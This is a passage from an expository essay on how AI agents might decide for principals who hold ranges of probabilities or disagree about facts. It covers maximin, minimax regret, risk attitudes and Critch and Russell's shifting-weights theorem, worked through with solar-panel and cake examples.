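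This is less of a problem if she makes many different bets. The proof of the limit on the price's log loss allows a new question in every round, so an agent could treat elections, harvests and court cases as one long series. But to learn λ from that series, it would have to assume that a client who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting harvests. It would also need to learn how each question turned out. If the bet is about whether the sun will change colour in ten years, the agent will have to buy the panels long before it finds out whether she was worth listening to.

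Even when there is a price, Kelly's rule needs an exact probability from the client to blend with it. Suppose the price of yes is 0.6 and she can say only that the probability of yes is between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the rule, the agent should bet on no if the probability is 0.5 and bet half her money on yes if it is 0.8.

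## Choosing for a principal who holds a range of probabilities

A client who says only that the probability of yes is between 0.5 and 0.8 has a belief set, a range of probabilities used in place of one exact number. If a ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 on yes, it is worth 50 cents to her at the low end of the range and 80 cents at the high end. Her agent can't calculate a single expected value, so it needs a rule for choosing based on the whole range.

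One such rule, suggested by Ellsberg's urn, is to judge each bet by its lowest possible probability of winning. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, so red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while blue's could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bettor who follows the rule prefers red to blue, because 1/3 is more than 0. She also prefers "blue or yellow", which always has a probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow", which might have a probability of only 1/3. No single probability for blue could explain both preferences.

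### Four rules

This bettor follows maximin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put into its standard form. The agent finds each option's lowest expected utility across the range, then picks the option with the highest minimum. With a range of 0.5 to 0.8, a yes ticket that costs 60 cents might be worth only 50, and a no ticket that costs 40 cents might be worth only 20, so the agent buys neither ticket.

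Under minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent picks the option whose largest regret across the principal's range of probabilities is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's at that probability.

The third rule, maximality, is much more permissive. The agent rejects an option only if some other option has higher expected utility at every probability in the range. It could buy a yes ticket, buy a no ticket or keep the money, because none of these is worse than another at every probability in the range. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, considers maximality the most natural starting point for people who hold a range of probabilities.

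Bewley's rule, named after the economist Truman Bewley, adds a preference for the status quo. The agent changes what the client already has only if every probability in the range favours the change. Here the agent would keep her money, as it would under maximin, but its reason would be that not every probability in the range favours a change.

### Ten solar panels again

Suppose the user who can afford ten solar panels thinks the probability of a green sun is between 0.3 and 0.8, and everyone else owns 54 green panels and 36 blue ones. The rules then recommend different purchases for her.

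If she cares about how many of her panels work, maximin leads the agent to buy 5 of each, which gives her 5 working panels under either sun. With 6 green and 4 blue, she could expect only 4.6 working panels at a probability of 0.3, and with 4 green and 6 blue, only 4.4 at a probability of 0.8.

If she cares about her share of the energy, maximin leads to matching, with 6 green and 4 blue. Matching guarantees her a 10% share and is the best split at a probability of 0.6, so no other split has as good a worst case if her range includes 0.6. Taylor's advice for undecided users therefore follows from maximin, provided the agent measures relative power.

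Now suppose the user puts the probability of a green sun between 0.65 and 0.9. The agent should buy more green panels, but fewer than the 10 it would buy for someone at the middle of that range. Under maximin it acts on 0.65, the end of her range nearest to the others' 60%, and the best split is about 8.5 green panels to 1.5 blue, or 9 and 1 in whole panels. With that split, her expected share is at least 10.2%, and it is 13.1% if the right probability is 0.9.

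The same reasoning applies to a Kelly bettor. If the price is 0.6 and her range is 0.7 to 0.8, the agent should bet as if her probability were 0.7 and stake a quarter of her money, instead of the half it would stake at 0.8. A range therefore reduces her bets much as fractional Kelly betting does, but maximin uses only the end of the range less favorable to the bet. Similarly, a user whose range is 0.65 to 0.66 gets the same panels as one whose range is 0.65 to 0.9.

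If the user knows nothing at all, her range runs from 0 to 1, and minimax regret favours blue, the colour that fewer people have bought. Matching gives her 5.6 percentage points less of the energy than ten green panels would under a green sun, and 11.7 points less than ten blue ones would under a blue sun. To even out these regrets, the agent should buy about 4.35 green panels and 5.65 blue ones, which gives her 8.2 points less than the best choice under either sun. This mix suits a user who wants to avoid missing a large gain.

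| Rule, and what the user cares about | Range of 0.3 to 0.8 | Range of 0.65 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, working panels | 5 green, 5 blue | 10 green |
| Maximin, share of the energy | 6 green, 4 blue | 9 green, 1 blue |
| Minimax regret, share of the energy | 4 green, 6 blue | 10 green |
| Maximality, share of the energy | Any split | 9 or 10 green |
| Bewley's rule, share of the energy | Whatever she already has | 9 or 10 green, partly depending on what she has |

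Maximality rules out no split for the wider range, because every split is best for some probability between 0.3 and 0.8. It would rule out nothing even if the range were 0.47 to 0.68. Under Bewley's rule, if one user with the wider range inherited ten green panels and another inherited ten blue ones, their agents would leave both sets of panels unchanged. If a user starts with cash, which produces no energy, the agent should buy panels, but the rule doesn't determine which ones.

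A different weakness of minimax regret is that the agent's decision can depend on options it would never choose. With complete ignorance and whole panels, the agent buys 4 green and 6 blue. If the shop then limits each customer to 6 blue panels, the agent can still make that purchase, but the most the user could have had under a blue sun falls from 21.7% to 14.3%. This lowers the regret under a blue sun for every remaining option, and the agent switches to 6 green and 4 blue.

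A comment under DiGiovanni's essay recommends work by Halpern and Leung, who give each probability in the set a weight and then apply a cautious rule to the weighted results. Suppose the user has two forecasts, 0.3 and 0.8, and trusts the 0.3 forecast half as much as the other. Under ordinary minimax regret, the agent would buy 4 green panels and 6 blue ones. If it halves every regret calculated from the 0.3 forecast, it would buy 6 green and 4 blue. The weights also change as evidence arrives, according to how well each probability predicted it. But a user who can't settle on a probability may find it just as hard to settle on weights.

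### Why not use a best guess?

DiGiovanni argues against precise Bayesians, who think that a rational person has an exact probability for everything and would tell the user to pick a number and stop worrying about rules. He starts with questions on which the evidence conflicts. His main example is whether campaigning to pause AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers more time, or it might hold back only the careful developers while others catch up. Someone who has thought hard about this may be unable to judge either result more likely, yet not think them equally likely. She could name a number if forced to, but he argues that it would be arbitrary and need not be what she believes.

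Giving every possibility equal weight, the obvious compromise, doesn't produce a neutral answer until someone decides what to weight equally. DiGiovanni makes this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. The probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

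Another objection, which DiGiovanni quotes from Gregory Lewis, is that people who make exact geopolitical forecasts do better than chance, so our best guesses about harder questions are worth something too. DiGiovanni doubts that this success carries over. He cites Philip Tetlock, who studied these forecasters and found no evidence that they can predict anything ten years ahead except the very obvious. This reply fits Taylor's example well, because her sun changes colour in ten years. It is weaker for a client who bets on something every week, since her agent can score her guesses and narrow her range of probabilities as results come in.

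Critics also claim that exact probabilities lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni considers this circular, because the critics usually define a better decision as one with higher expected utility, which already requires an exact probability. Comparing the approaches' average results over many practice problems has the same difficulty, because someone must first decide how likely each kind of problem is.

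The objection I would expect a solar-panel buyer to raise is simpler: why should two arbitrary numbers be better than one?

DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary but argues that a range still involves less arbitrary choice than an exact probability. In the panel example, this is sometimes true. Under maximin, ranges of 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.25 to 0.85 both lead to 6 green panels and 4 blue, so the user needn't worry about exactly where her range ends. But once the whole range is above 0.6, its lower end matters as much as an exact probability would. Moving it from 0.65 to 0.62 reduces the best number of green panels from 8.5 to 7.

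A little new evidence can leave an undecided person undecided, just as a small rebate on one of the election funds can. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter for an AI pause, with nearly 34,000 signatures, gains about 6,000 more. Someone with a wide range of probabilities should adjust all of them, but need not start to favour the pause.

To raise the lower end of her range from 0.3 to 0.6, the panel buyer needs evidence that is 3.5 times as likely before a green sun as before a blue one. A study that could provide a ratio of at most 2 would raise the lower end to no more than 0.46, and her agent would still match. Two independent studies that each favored green by a ratio of 2 would raise it to 0.63, and the agent would then buy more green panels.

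Some philosophers reject belief sets because maximality permits too much. Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets affect population growth, which affects nature, technology and the economy for centuries. Someone who cares about all of these effects may have such a wide range of probabilities that maximality lets her give to either charity. DiGiovanni replies that the difficulty comes from the ambitious goal of taking all of these effects into account. Maximality does forbid walking blindly into traffic, because staying on the pavement is safer under every sensible probability.

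Where the rule permits several options, he suggests choosing between them for other reasons, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences. He also asks whether minimax regret or some kind of hedging could give more guidance. The panel buyer could use matching to choose among the permitted splits. She can't say which split is best, but she may have a separate reason not to fall behind her neighbours.

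### Plans that the agent later wants to change

An agent that uses maximin can make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. Suppose a client wins $90 if the marble drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it isn't yellow, her agent bets on red or blue, and she wins $90 if the bet is right. Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the mix of marbles, so it is worth $60. The plan to bet on red might be worth only $30, so the agent plans to bet on blue.

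Someone then draws a marble and announces that it isn't yellow. Red now has a probability of at least 1/3, while blue's might be 0, so the agent would pay $10 to switch its bet to red. But before the draw, a policy of paying to switch might have been worth as little as $20, while the original plan was worth exactly $60. An agent with one exact probability, updated in the standard way, would have no reason to switch.

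Maximality creates a similar problem. Suppose the user has ten green panels and a $20 voucher, and her range is 0.3 to 0.8. Maximality permits the agent to swap all of this for ten blue panels, since neither option is better at every probability in that range. The rule also permits the agent to then swap the blue panels for ten green ones without a voucher. After both swaps, the user has ten green panels again but has lost the $20 voucher. Bewley's rule would prevent the first swap.

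DiGiovanni replies that an agent with a belief set never has to prefer the steps that lead to such a loss, and that it can avoid them by taking its earlier choices and plans into account. This seems practical for software, which can store a plan and keep to it. But the agent in the urn example would then have to bet on blue even though its rule now favours red, and a client who checked only after the announcement might find that hard to understand.

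### Choices that offset each other

An agent that considers each choice separately can also miss good hedges. Suppose someone offers the user two contracts. The first pays her $100 if the sun turns green and costs her $100 if it turns blue. The second costs her $90 if it turns green and pays her $120 if it turns blue. If her probability for green ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, the first contract has an expected value between −$40 and $60, and the second between −$48 and $57. An agent that applied Bewley's rule to each contract separately would refuse both, although accepting both would make her $10 if the sun turns green and $20 if it turns blue.

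Hedging can help even with a choice that the user can't divide. Suppose she earns $50,000 and could move to a town where a new job will pay $100,000 if the sun turns green and nothing if it turns blue. Moving has an expected value between $30,000 and $80,000. Maximin favours staying, because the expected value of moving could be as low as $30,000. Minimax regret favours moving, because she could lose up to $30,000 in expectation by staying but only up to $20,000 by moving.

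But if she can bet on the sun at the market's 60/40 odds, she doesn't have to choose between these rules. She can take the job and bet $40,000 on blue, which returns $100,000 if she wins. She then ends up with $60,000 under either sun, which beats staying at every probability. This works because the job is worth more than $50,000 at the market's odds, and the bet lets her use those odds in place of her own unsettled belief.

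No such hedge exists if nobody will take the other side of the bet, or if she stands to lose something money can't replace, such as time with a sick parent. In the discussion under DiGiovanni's essay, one critic argued that a best guess is what counts when a decision matters and has only two options. DiGiovanni would let her decide for other reasons, but her agent may not know them.

### Whose caution?

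Two users with the same range of probabilities and the same wish for energy can want different panels if one follows maximin and the other minimises regret. An agent therefore needs to know its user's decision rule as well as their beliefs and goals. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for attitudes to risk, where the probabilities are known but people differ in how much they mind a bad result.

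*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three views. On the permissive view, whoever makes the choice may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On the required view, they must use one particular attitude, whatever the other person's is. On the deferential view, they must use the other person's attitude if they can find it out.

The choice between these views depends partly on why the principal is cautious. Some people value safety for its own sake, so an agent that gambles with their savings deprives them of that safety even if the gamble succeeds. Others are cautious only as a way of getting what they want. The paper compares this second kind of caution to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for her has no reason to copy. But people may care more about their cautious character than the shopper does about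 her habit, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

If the agent can't find out the user's attitude, it could follow Buchak's principle and adopt the most cautious reasonable one. No single probability is more cautious than another, but given a belief set, the agent can be cautious about the whole range. Orri Stefánsson extends Buchak's principle this way by treating ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, as another kind of risk aversion. For the panel buyer, that favours maximin, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should guarantee her five working panels or a tenth of the energy.

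Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for Rethink Priorities, dispute Buchak's principle itself. In Buchak's example, passengers cannot fault a driver who makes them late by stopping to repair broken seatbelts, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. They reply that an overcautious financial adviser does give a client grounds for complaint, because he deprives her of a chance at larger gains. This is close to the difference between maximin and minimax regret. An agent using maximin considers only how badly the user might do, while one using minimax regret also considers what the user might miss.

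### One user or a million

An agent may also act for more people than its user. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent could act for a "low-level" agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or a "high-level" one, such as the company that designs a million cars or the government that regulates them. She argues that the right amount of caution differs between the two.

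In Thoma's first example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more people in expectation (1.5 rather than 1), but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

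A designer has to settle many such cases at once. If the centre faces 100 of them, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a designer who always chose the certain rescue would be unreasonably cautious.

Her second example is a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A single driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such encounters, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

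The number of repetitions matters a great deal. Thoma also considers a gamble with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which still saves slightly more people on average than the certain rescue. Over 100 cases, that gamble would save 102 people on average but would do worse than the certain rescue about 46% of the time. The designer would need around 27,000 cases to bring the chance of doing worse down to 1%.

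Thoma assumes that the agent knows the exact probabilities and that the cases are independent. Neither assumption holds in the sun example. If a designer's million agents all buy green panels and the sun turns blue, all million users lose their electricity together. Making the same choice for many users therefore gives the designer no reason to take more risk than a single user would, and arguably a reason to be more careful.

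Repetition doesn't remove uncertainty about a probability either. Suppose the rescue gamble has the same unknown probability of success in every case, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Over 100 cases, the gamble will save about 60 people if the probability is 0.2 and about 180 if it is 0.6, compared with 100 for the certain rescue. The designer still has to choose between maximin, minimax regret and the other rules.

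The two perspectives can differ in another way when everyone depends on the same fact. Suppose a designer has 1,000 users with ten panels each. If every agent buys 5 green panels and 5 blue ones, 5,000 panels will work under either sun. If half the agents buy only green panels and the other half only blue ones, 5,000 panels will still work. A designer who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer one policy to the other, but under the second, 500 users will have no electricity.

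Thoma finds drawbacks on both sides. Acting for the user respects reasonable disagreement about risk and spares owners from living with a choice they would never have made, but it can produce results that are almost certainly worse overall. Acting for the designer or regulator avoids those results but gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make. She adds that engineers normally build AI systems to maximise the expected value of some objective, which makes the systems neutral about risk. Risk neutrality suits the perspective of the designer or regulator, so engineers have tended to adopt that perspective without discussing it.

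### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents by the kind of product a developer sells. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, and its developer sets or heavily limits its attitude to risk. They also list several arrangements in between, such as an agent that copies its user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, and a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.

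A proxy would need to learn how its user feels about unknown probabilities as well as known ones. It could watch her bet on something like Ellsberg's urn, where the pair of choices people usually make would suggest maximin. But Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices in hypothetical gambles predict their real behavior poorly, and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. They mainly study aversion to bad outcomes and largely set aside aversion to unknown probabilities, so developers have even less evidence about the latter.

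They also point out that automation can change how much caution makes sense for a single person. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, although it gains $125 on average. Over 100 such tosses, the average gain is $12,500 and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions for one user therefore puts her in a position like that of Thoma's designer, as long as the decisions are independent and the losses are small enough for her to keep going.

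They model off-the-shelf tools on the menu of funds that investment companies offer. An example from the brokerage Charles Schwab shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014 in three portfolios. The conservative one reached about $390,000 and never lost more than 14%, while the aggressive one reached about $892,000 but at one point had lost 44%. An investor can compare these figures without knowing any decision theory.

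A developer can't offer such a record for a sun that has never changed colour, but it can show the user what each split would give her. With 9 green panels and 1 blue one, for example, she would have 14.3% of the energy under a green sun and one working panel under a blue one. She doesn't need to give a probability to decide whether to accept that.

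## Alice and Bob, who disagree about the facts

A single user can compare what each split of solar panels would give her and decide what she is willing to accept. Two users who share an agent may look at the same figures and want different panels because they expect different amounts of sunlight. Like the members of the investment club who gave the incumbent a 2/3 and a 1/3 chance, each has an exact probability, but the two probabilities differ.

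If Alice and Bob agreed about the odds, their agent could rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls it the seminal work on combining people's preferences under risk. The theorem assumes that the agent and every member of a group maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. It also assumes that the agent respects the Pareto principle, which means that whenever every member considers one option at least as good as another, the agent does too. Harsanyi proved that an agent meeting these conditions maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

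Suppose the agent gives Alice a weight of 0.6 and Bob a weight of 0.4. A beach holiday worth 10 to Alice and 5 to Bob scores 8, while a mountain holiday worth 6 to her and 12 to him scores 8.4, so the agent books the mountain holiday. A weather forecast could change each holiday's expected value, but it would never change the weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Alice and Bob have to settle them between themselves.

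### A robot that divides a cake

Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights stop working when the principals have different priors. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that can split a cake equally between them or give it all to one of them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about its colour. But Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

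If the robot always cuts the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs and Bob expects 27 by his, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Let *r* be Alice's weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it scores 20. The robot gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, and cuts the cake in between. The colour makes no difference to these scores. At exactly 2/3 or 1/3 two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but then one owner could never get more than half a cake.

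Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs. Always cutting the cake is not Pareto-optimal in this sense.

### Weights that follow the predictions

Their theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy. The agent starts with a weight for each principal and, at each step, chooses the act *x* that maximises

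*w*₁ × P₁(*o* | do(*a*)) × E₁(*x*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*o* | do(*a*)) × E₂(*x*).

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are Alice's and Bob's starting weights, which add up to 1. P₁(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability, under Alice's prior, of everything the agent has observed so far, given what the agent did. E₁(*x*) is the utility Alice should expect, by her own updated beliefs, if the agent does *x* now and keeps to its plan afterwards. Bob's terms are defined the same way. Because the value of an act depends on what the agent will do later, the designer has to work out the plan backwards from the last step.

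The agent uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted its observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the two products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. The robot would settle the bet the same way for any starting weight between about 0.18 and 0.82.

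A milder disagreement needn't affect who gets the cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% confident, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still cut it. Both would want that, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their probabilities would always be equal, so the weights would never change, which is Harsanyi's result.

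The proof starts from the fact that the robot can choose between policies at random. The pairs of expected utilities that it can give Alice and Bob therefore form a convex shape, and every point on the outer edge of that shape maximises some weighted sum of the two. Critch and Russell treat the weights as probabilities by imagining a single principal who tosses a weighted coin at the start. On heads she has Alice's utilities and lives in a world that works as Alice believes, and on tails she has Bob's utilities and lives in the world as Bob believes it to be. The best policy for this imaginary principal is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob. As the robot observes the world, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities that the coin landed heads or tails, and these probabilities are the shifting weights.

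The weights therefore change in the same way as wealth in a market of Kelly bettors. A third owner with no opinion could keep the same weight by adopting the weighted average of the other two owners' beliefs, just as an undecided client keeps her share of the wealth by matching the market price.

The shifting weights also solve a problem with averaging beliefs. *Dynamic rationality* requires a group to reach the same belief whether its members learn something before or after they combine their opinions, and *Consensus in Motion* (2025) considers it a plausible constraint on groups. Suppose Alice and Bob see a smudged receipt that is twice as likely if the cake is red. If they first average their beliefs to 0.5 and then update, they get 0.667. If each updates first, Alice moves to 0.947 and Bob to 0.182, and the average is 0.565. But Alice's prior made the receipt more likely than Bob's did,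 by 1.9 to 1.1. If the agent shifts the weights to that ratio, the average becomes 0.667 again.

The result first appeared in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Desai, Critch and Russell presented a version of it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Critch told Filan (2020) in an interview that the mathematics was easy and that hardly anyone had bothered to combine disagreement with decisions made over time. He also stressed that the weights can move far, because the agent settles another small bet at every step. Suppose Alice gives every day a 60% chance of rain, Bob gives it 40%, and Alice is right. In a typical run of 100 days, 60 are rainy, and Bob's weight falls from a half to about 0.03%.

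### A bet that costs a pillow

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) questions whether an arrangement is good merely because everyone expects to gain from it. It tells a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz put the probability that the filling was natural at 0.9, and Wilson put it at 0.1. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, since they could find out who was right only by cutting it open.

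Each expected to make 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. Together they were certain to lose $50, since the $100 only moved from one to the other. By Stiglitz's own beliefs, the bet would cost Wilson $85 on average, more than twice what Stiglitz expected to gain.

Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a belief-neutral criterion for such cases, under which an arrangement counts as inefficient only if it is inefficient under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. The planner therefore doesn't have to know which belief is right. Here, the mixtures are every probability of a natural filling from 0.1 to 0.9, and the planner calculates what both parties can expect at each one, using the same probability for both.

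One version of the criterion compares total welfare, counting the two men equally. The bet lowers their total wealth by $50 whatever is in the pillow, so not betting is better under every belief. Another version doesn't rely on equal weighting. It tests whether, under each belief, some other arrangement would be better for both men. Under Stiglitz's belief, Wilson could pay him $80 and leave the pillow alone. Stiglitz would then have $80 instead of an expected $35, and Wilson would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. Under Wilson's belief, the payment would go the other way, and a suitable payment exists for every probability in between.

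The criterion often gives no answer. Suppose removing a poisonous pillow from circulation is worth $100, and Wilson instead thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow is poisonous. The bet then produces an average net gain of $85 by his beliefs and an average net loss of $35 by Stiglitz's. The planner would need to know whether the chance of poison is above 1/3, which is what Wilson and Stiglitz disagree about. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such a case.

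When nobody is betting, though, an agent can help a group by using a total that its members agree on. Suppose an agent manages the cars of 100 drivers who all accept that ten of them will crash this year, but each puts his own chance at 1%. Wearing a seat belt is a nuisance equal to 5 units of harm, and it prevents 100 units in a crash. Every driver would refuse to wear one, because he expects it to prevent only 1 unit. But under any set of probabilities that adds up to ten expected crashes, seat belts impose 500 units of harm on the group and prevent an expected 1,000.

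### The cake under any single belief

The belief-neutral criterion reverses the robot's verdict on the cake. The bet gives the winner 30 and the loser nothing, a total of 30 whatever the colour. Cutting the cake gives Alice and Bob 40 between them. If both count equally, sharing is therefore better under any single belief about the colour.

The same result holds however much each person counts. For every probability of red from 0.1 to 0.9, some other division is better for both Alice and Bob, although the robot may need a lottery to produce it.

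| Probability of a red cake | What the bet gives Alice and Bob | A division that is better for both | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 and 3 | 20% chance of cutting it, otherwise all to Alice | 28 and 4 |
| 0.7 | 21 and 9 | 60% chance of cutting it, otherwise all to Alice | 24 and 12 |
| 0.5 | 15 and 15 | Cut it | 20 and 20 |
| 0.3 | 9 and 21 | 60% chance of cutting it, otherwise all to Bob | 12 and 24 |
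| 0.1 | 3 and 27 | 20% chance of cutting it, otherwise all to Bob | 4 and 28 |

No single row suits every belief, so the robot couldn't choose one of these lotteries without taking a side. But it can always split the cake between them. No division is better for both than 20 each, whatever the chance of red, so the criterion counts sharing as efficient.

This verdict depends on the second half of a cake being worth less than the first. Suppose the investment club puts $5,000 into each of the two election funds, which gives it $10,500 whoever wins. Each member expects $7,000 if whoever predicted the election correctly takes everything, and $5,250 if they share. If the members care only about their expected dollars, the belief-neutral criterion gives no reason to object to the bet, because the total is $10,500 either way.

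Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, are more reluctant to overrule the parties. They accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. On their account, one option dominates another only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs and some single belief would justify all of those preferences. The cake bet fails the second condition, because the probability of red would have to be at least 2/3 to justify Alice's preference and at most 1/3 to justify Bob's. Sharing doesn't dominate the bet either, because both prefer the bet, so the robot has no ranking of the two options.

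A shared belief could justify the bet if Alice and Bob had different tastes. Suppose Alice loves red cake and Bob loves green, so that each values a whole cake of their favourite colour at 50, and half a cake of either colour still at 20. If both give each colour a probability of 0.5, then giving red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob, as the bet does, has an expected value of 25 for each, which is more than the 20 they would each get from splitting the cake.

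Brunnermeier and colleagues make a stronger assumption than Gilboa and colleagues do, because their planner is sure that somebody's belief is distorted, for example by overconfidence. They deliberately set aside people who disagree only because they have different priors, and they note the view that rational people may differ in their priors just as they differ in how they feel about risk. Critch and Russell's principals may be such people. The belief-neutral criterion therefore gives the robot a strong reason to refuse the bet only if it knows that Alice or Bob has reasoned badly, and a robot will seldom know that. Alice and Bob might also simply enjoy betting, which Brunnermeier and colleagues say a planner can find out by asking. If the thrill were worth more than 5 to each of them, it would make up for the lost cake.

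### While minds can still change

Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs when they create the robot, and that neither wants to revise their own any further. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, but two people who have just started to share an assistant will rarely meet it. Critch told Filan that in his experience, whenever people seem to disagree persistently, more talking uncovers a misunderstanding or a difference in what they know. For example, Alice and Bob might seem to disagree about a cake because she is thinking of the icing and he is thinking of the sponge.

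People can also change their minds by thinking, without new evidence. The framework doesn't account for this because it treats principals as perfect users of Bayes' rule, which Critch considers a major shortcoming. Suppose Bob thinks about it overnight and decides that red and green are equally likely. The bet is now worth only 15 to him, and he would rather share. But if the robot committed itself to the bet the day before, it will still act on the belief he has given up.

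The damage is much greater if the robot makes more than one decision. Suppose it will divide ten cakes of equal value, and only the colour of the first is in dispute. If that cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and stays there, so the robot gives her all ten. Both of them liked this plan at the start because each expected to get 270 from it, compared with 200 from sharing. Bob may agree with Alice about everything once he has seen the first cake, but that doesn't restore his influence, because the weights depend on his prior predictions.

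Critch does not recommend running an agent this way. He described the theorem to Filan as a fact about what Pareto-optimal agents do, and said many bad outcomes can follow from it. In his worst case, everyone signs up to such an agent because it looks excellent by their own beliefs, and those with false beliefs end up badly hurt.

He values Pareto-optimality for a different reason: people are more likely to cooperate on a plan if each of them prefers it to going alone. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy their own robot and expect 23 from it. They would turn down a shared robot that always cuts the cake, since that gives them only 20, but accept one that settles the bet. Critch and Russell have larger cases in mind, such as two countries that could share a powerful AI system or race to build one each. If a race would be disastrous, an unfair bet that brings both sides in might be better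 than a fair arrangement that neither will join.

So the robot's choice should depend on whether the disagreement has settled and on what happens if one of them walks away. While Alice and Bob are still talking, sharing is the better default because both keep a say and can still agree to bet later. After a bet, the loser could regain his influence only if the winner gave it back. But waiting could lose them the chance to bet, because Bob will no longer accept once they have seen a red cake. If they are about to see the cake and neither has changed their mind, the robot could limit the bet to the first cake and share the other nine. Each would then expect 207, which is still more than 200, and the loser would miss out on half a cake instead of five cakes' worth.

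The agent should also get Alice and Bob to tell each other what they know first. Suppose Alice has seen the baker's order and knows that the cake is red. If she keeps quiet, she wins the bet and gets 30, but if she tells Bob, they share the cake and she gets 20. Critch and Russell suggest that principals might exchange information for a change in the weights, so Alice could ask for a larger starting weight in return for showing Bob the order. But Bob would have to agree to the change before he knew what she had to tell him.

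If both still want the full bet after all this, the case for refusing is weak. The robot works for them and, unlike a government planner, has no authority to overrule an informed instruction from both of them.

### Planners who distrust the beliefs they combine

Economists usually ask what a planner should do if it has to apply the same beliefs to everyone, which is a harder question than Critch and Russell's. Work since the late 1970s has shown that a planner with one exact belief can't both respect every unanimous preference and give everyone's tastes some weight, unless everyone has the same belief. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extended this to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. The planner must still ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone finds *most* plausible.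 Alice and Bob could have nearly identical views and still not meet this condition, because their favourite probabilities differed slightly.

Critch and Russell's robot avoids this because it keeps two sets of beliefs and never combines them. The drawback is that it behaves as if it cared more about Alice when the cake is red and more about Bob when the cake is green.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted and imagines an opponent who can change the true odds to make a policy turn out badly. The opponent incurs a penalty for moving the odds away from the beliefs the planner considers plausible. The penalty is the size of the move, measured by relative entropy, times a number λ, so a smaller λ makes the planner more cautious. Mudekereza proves that this planner will adopt a single person's belief and ignore the rest.

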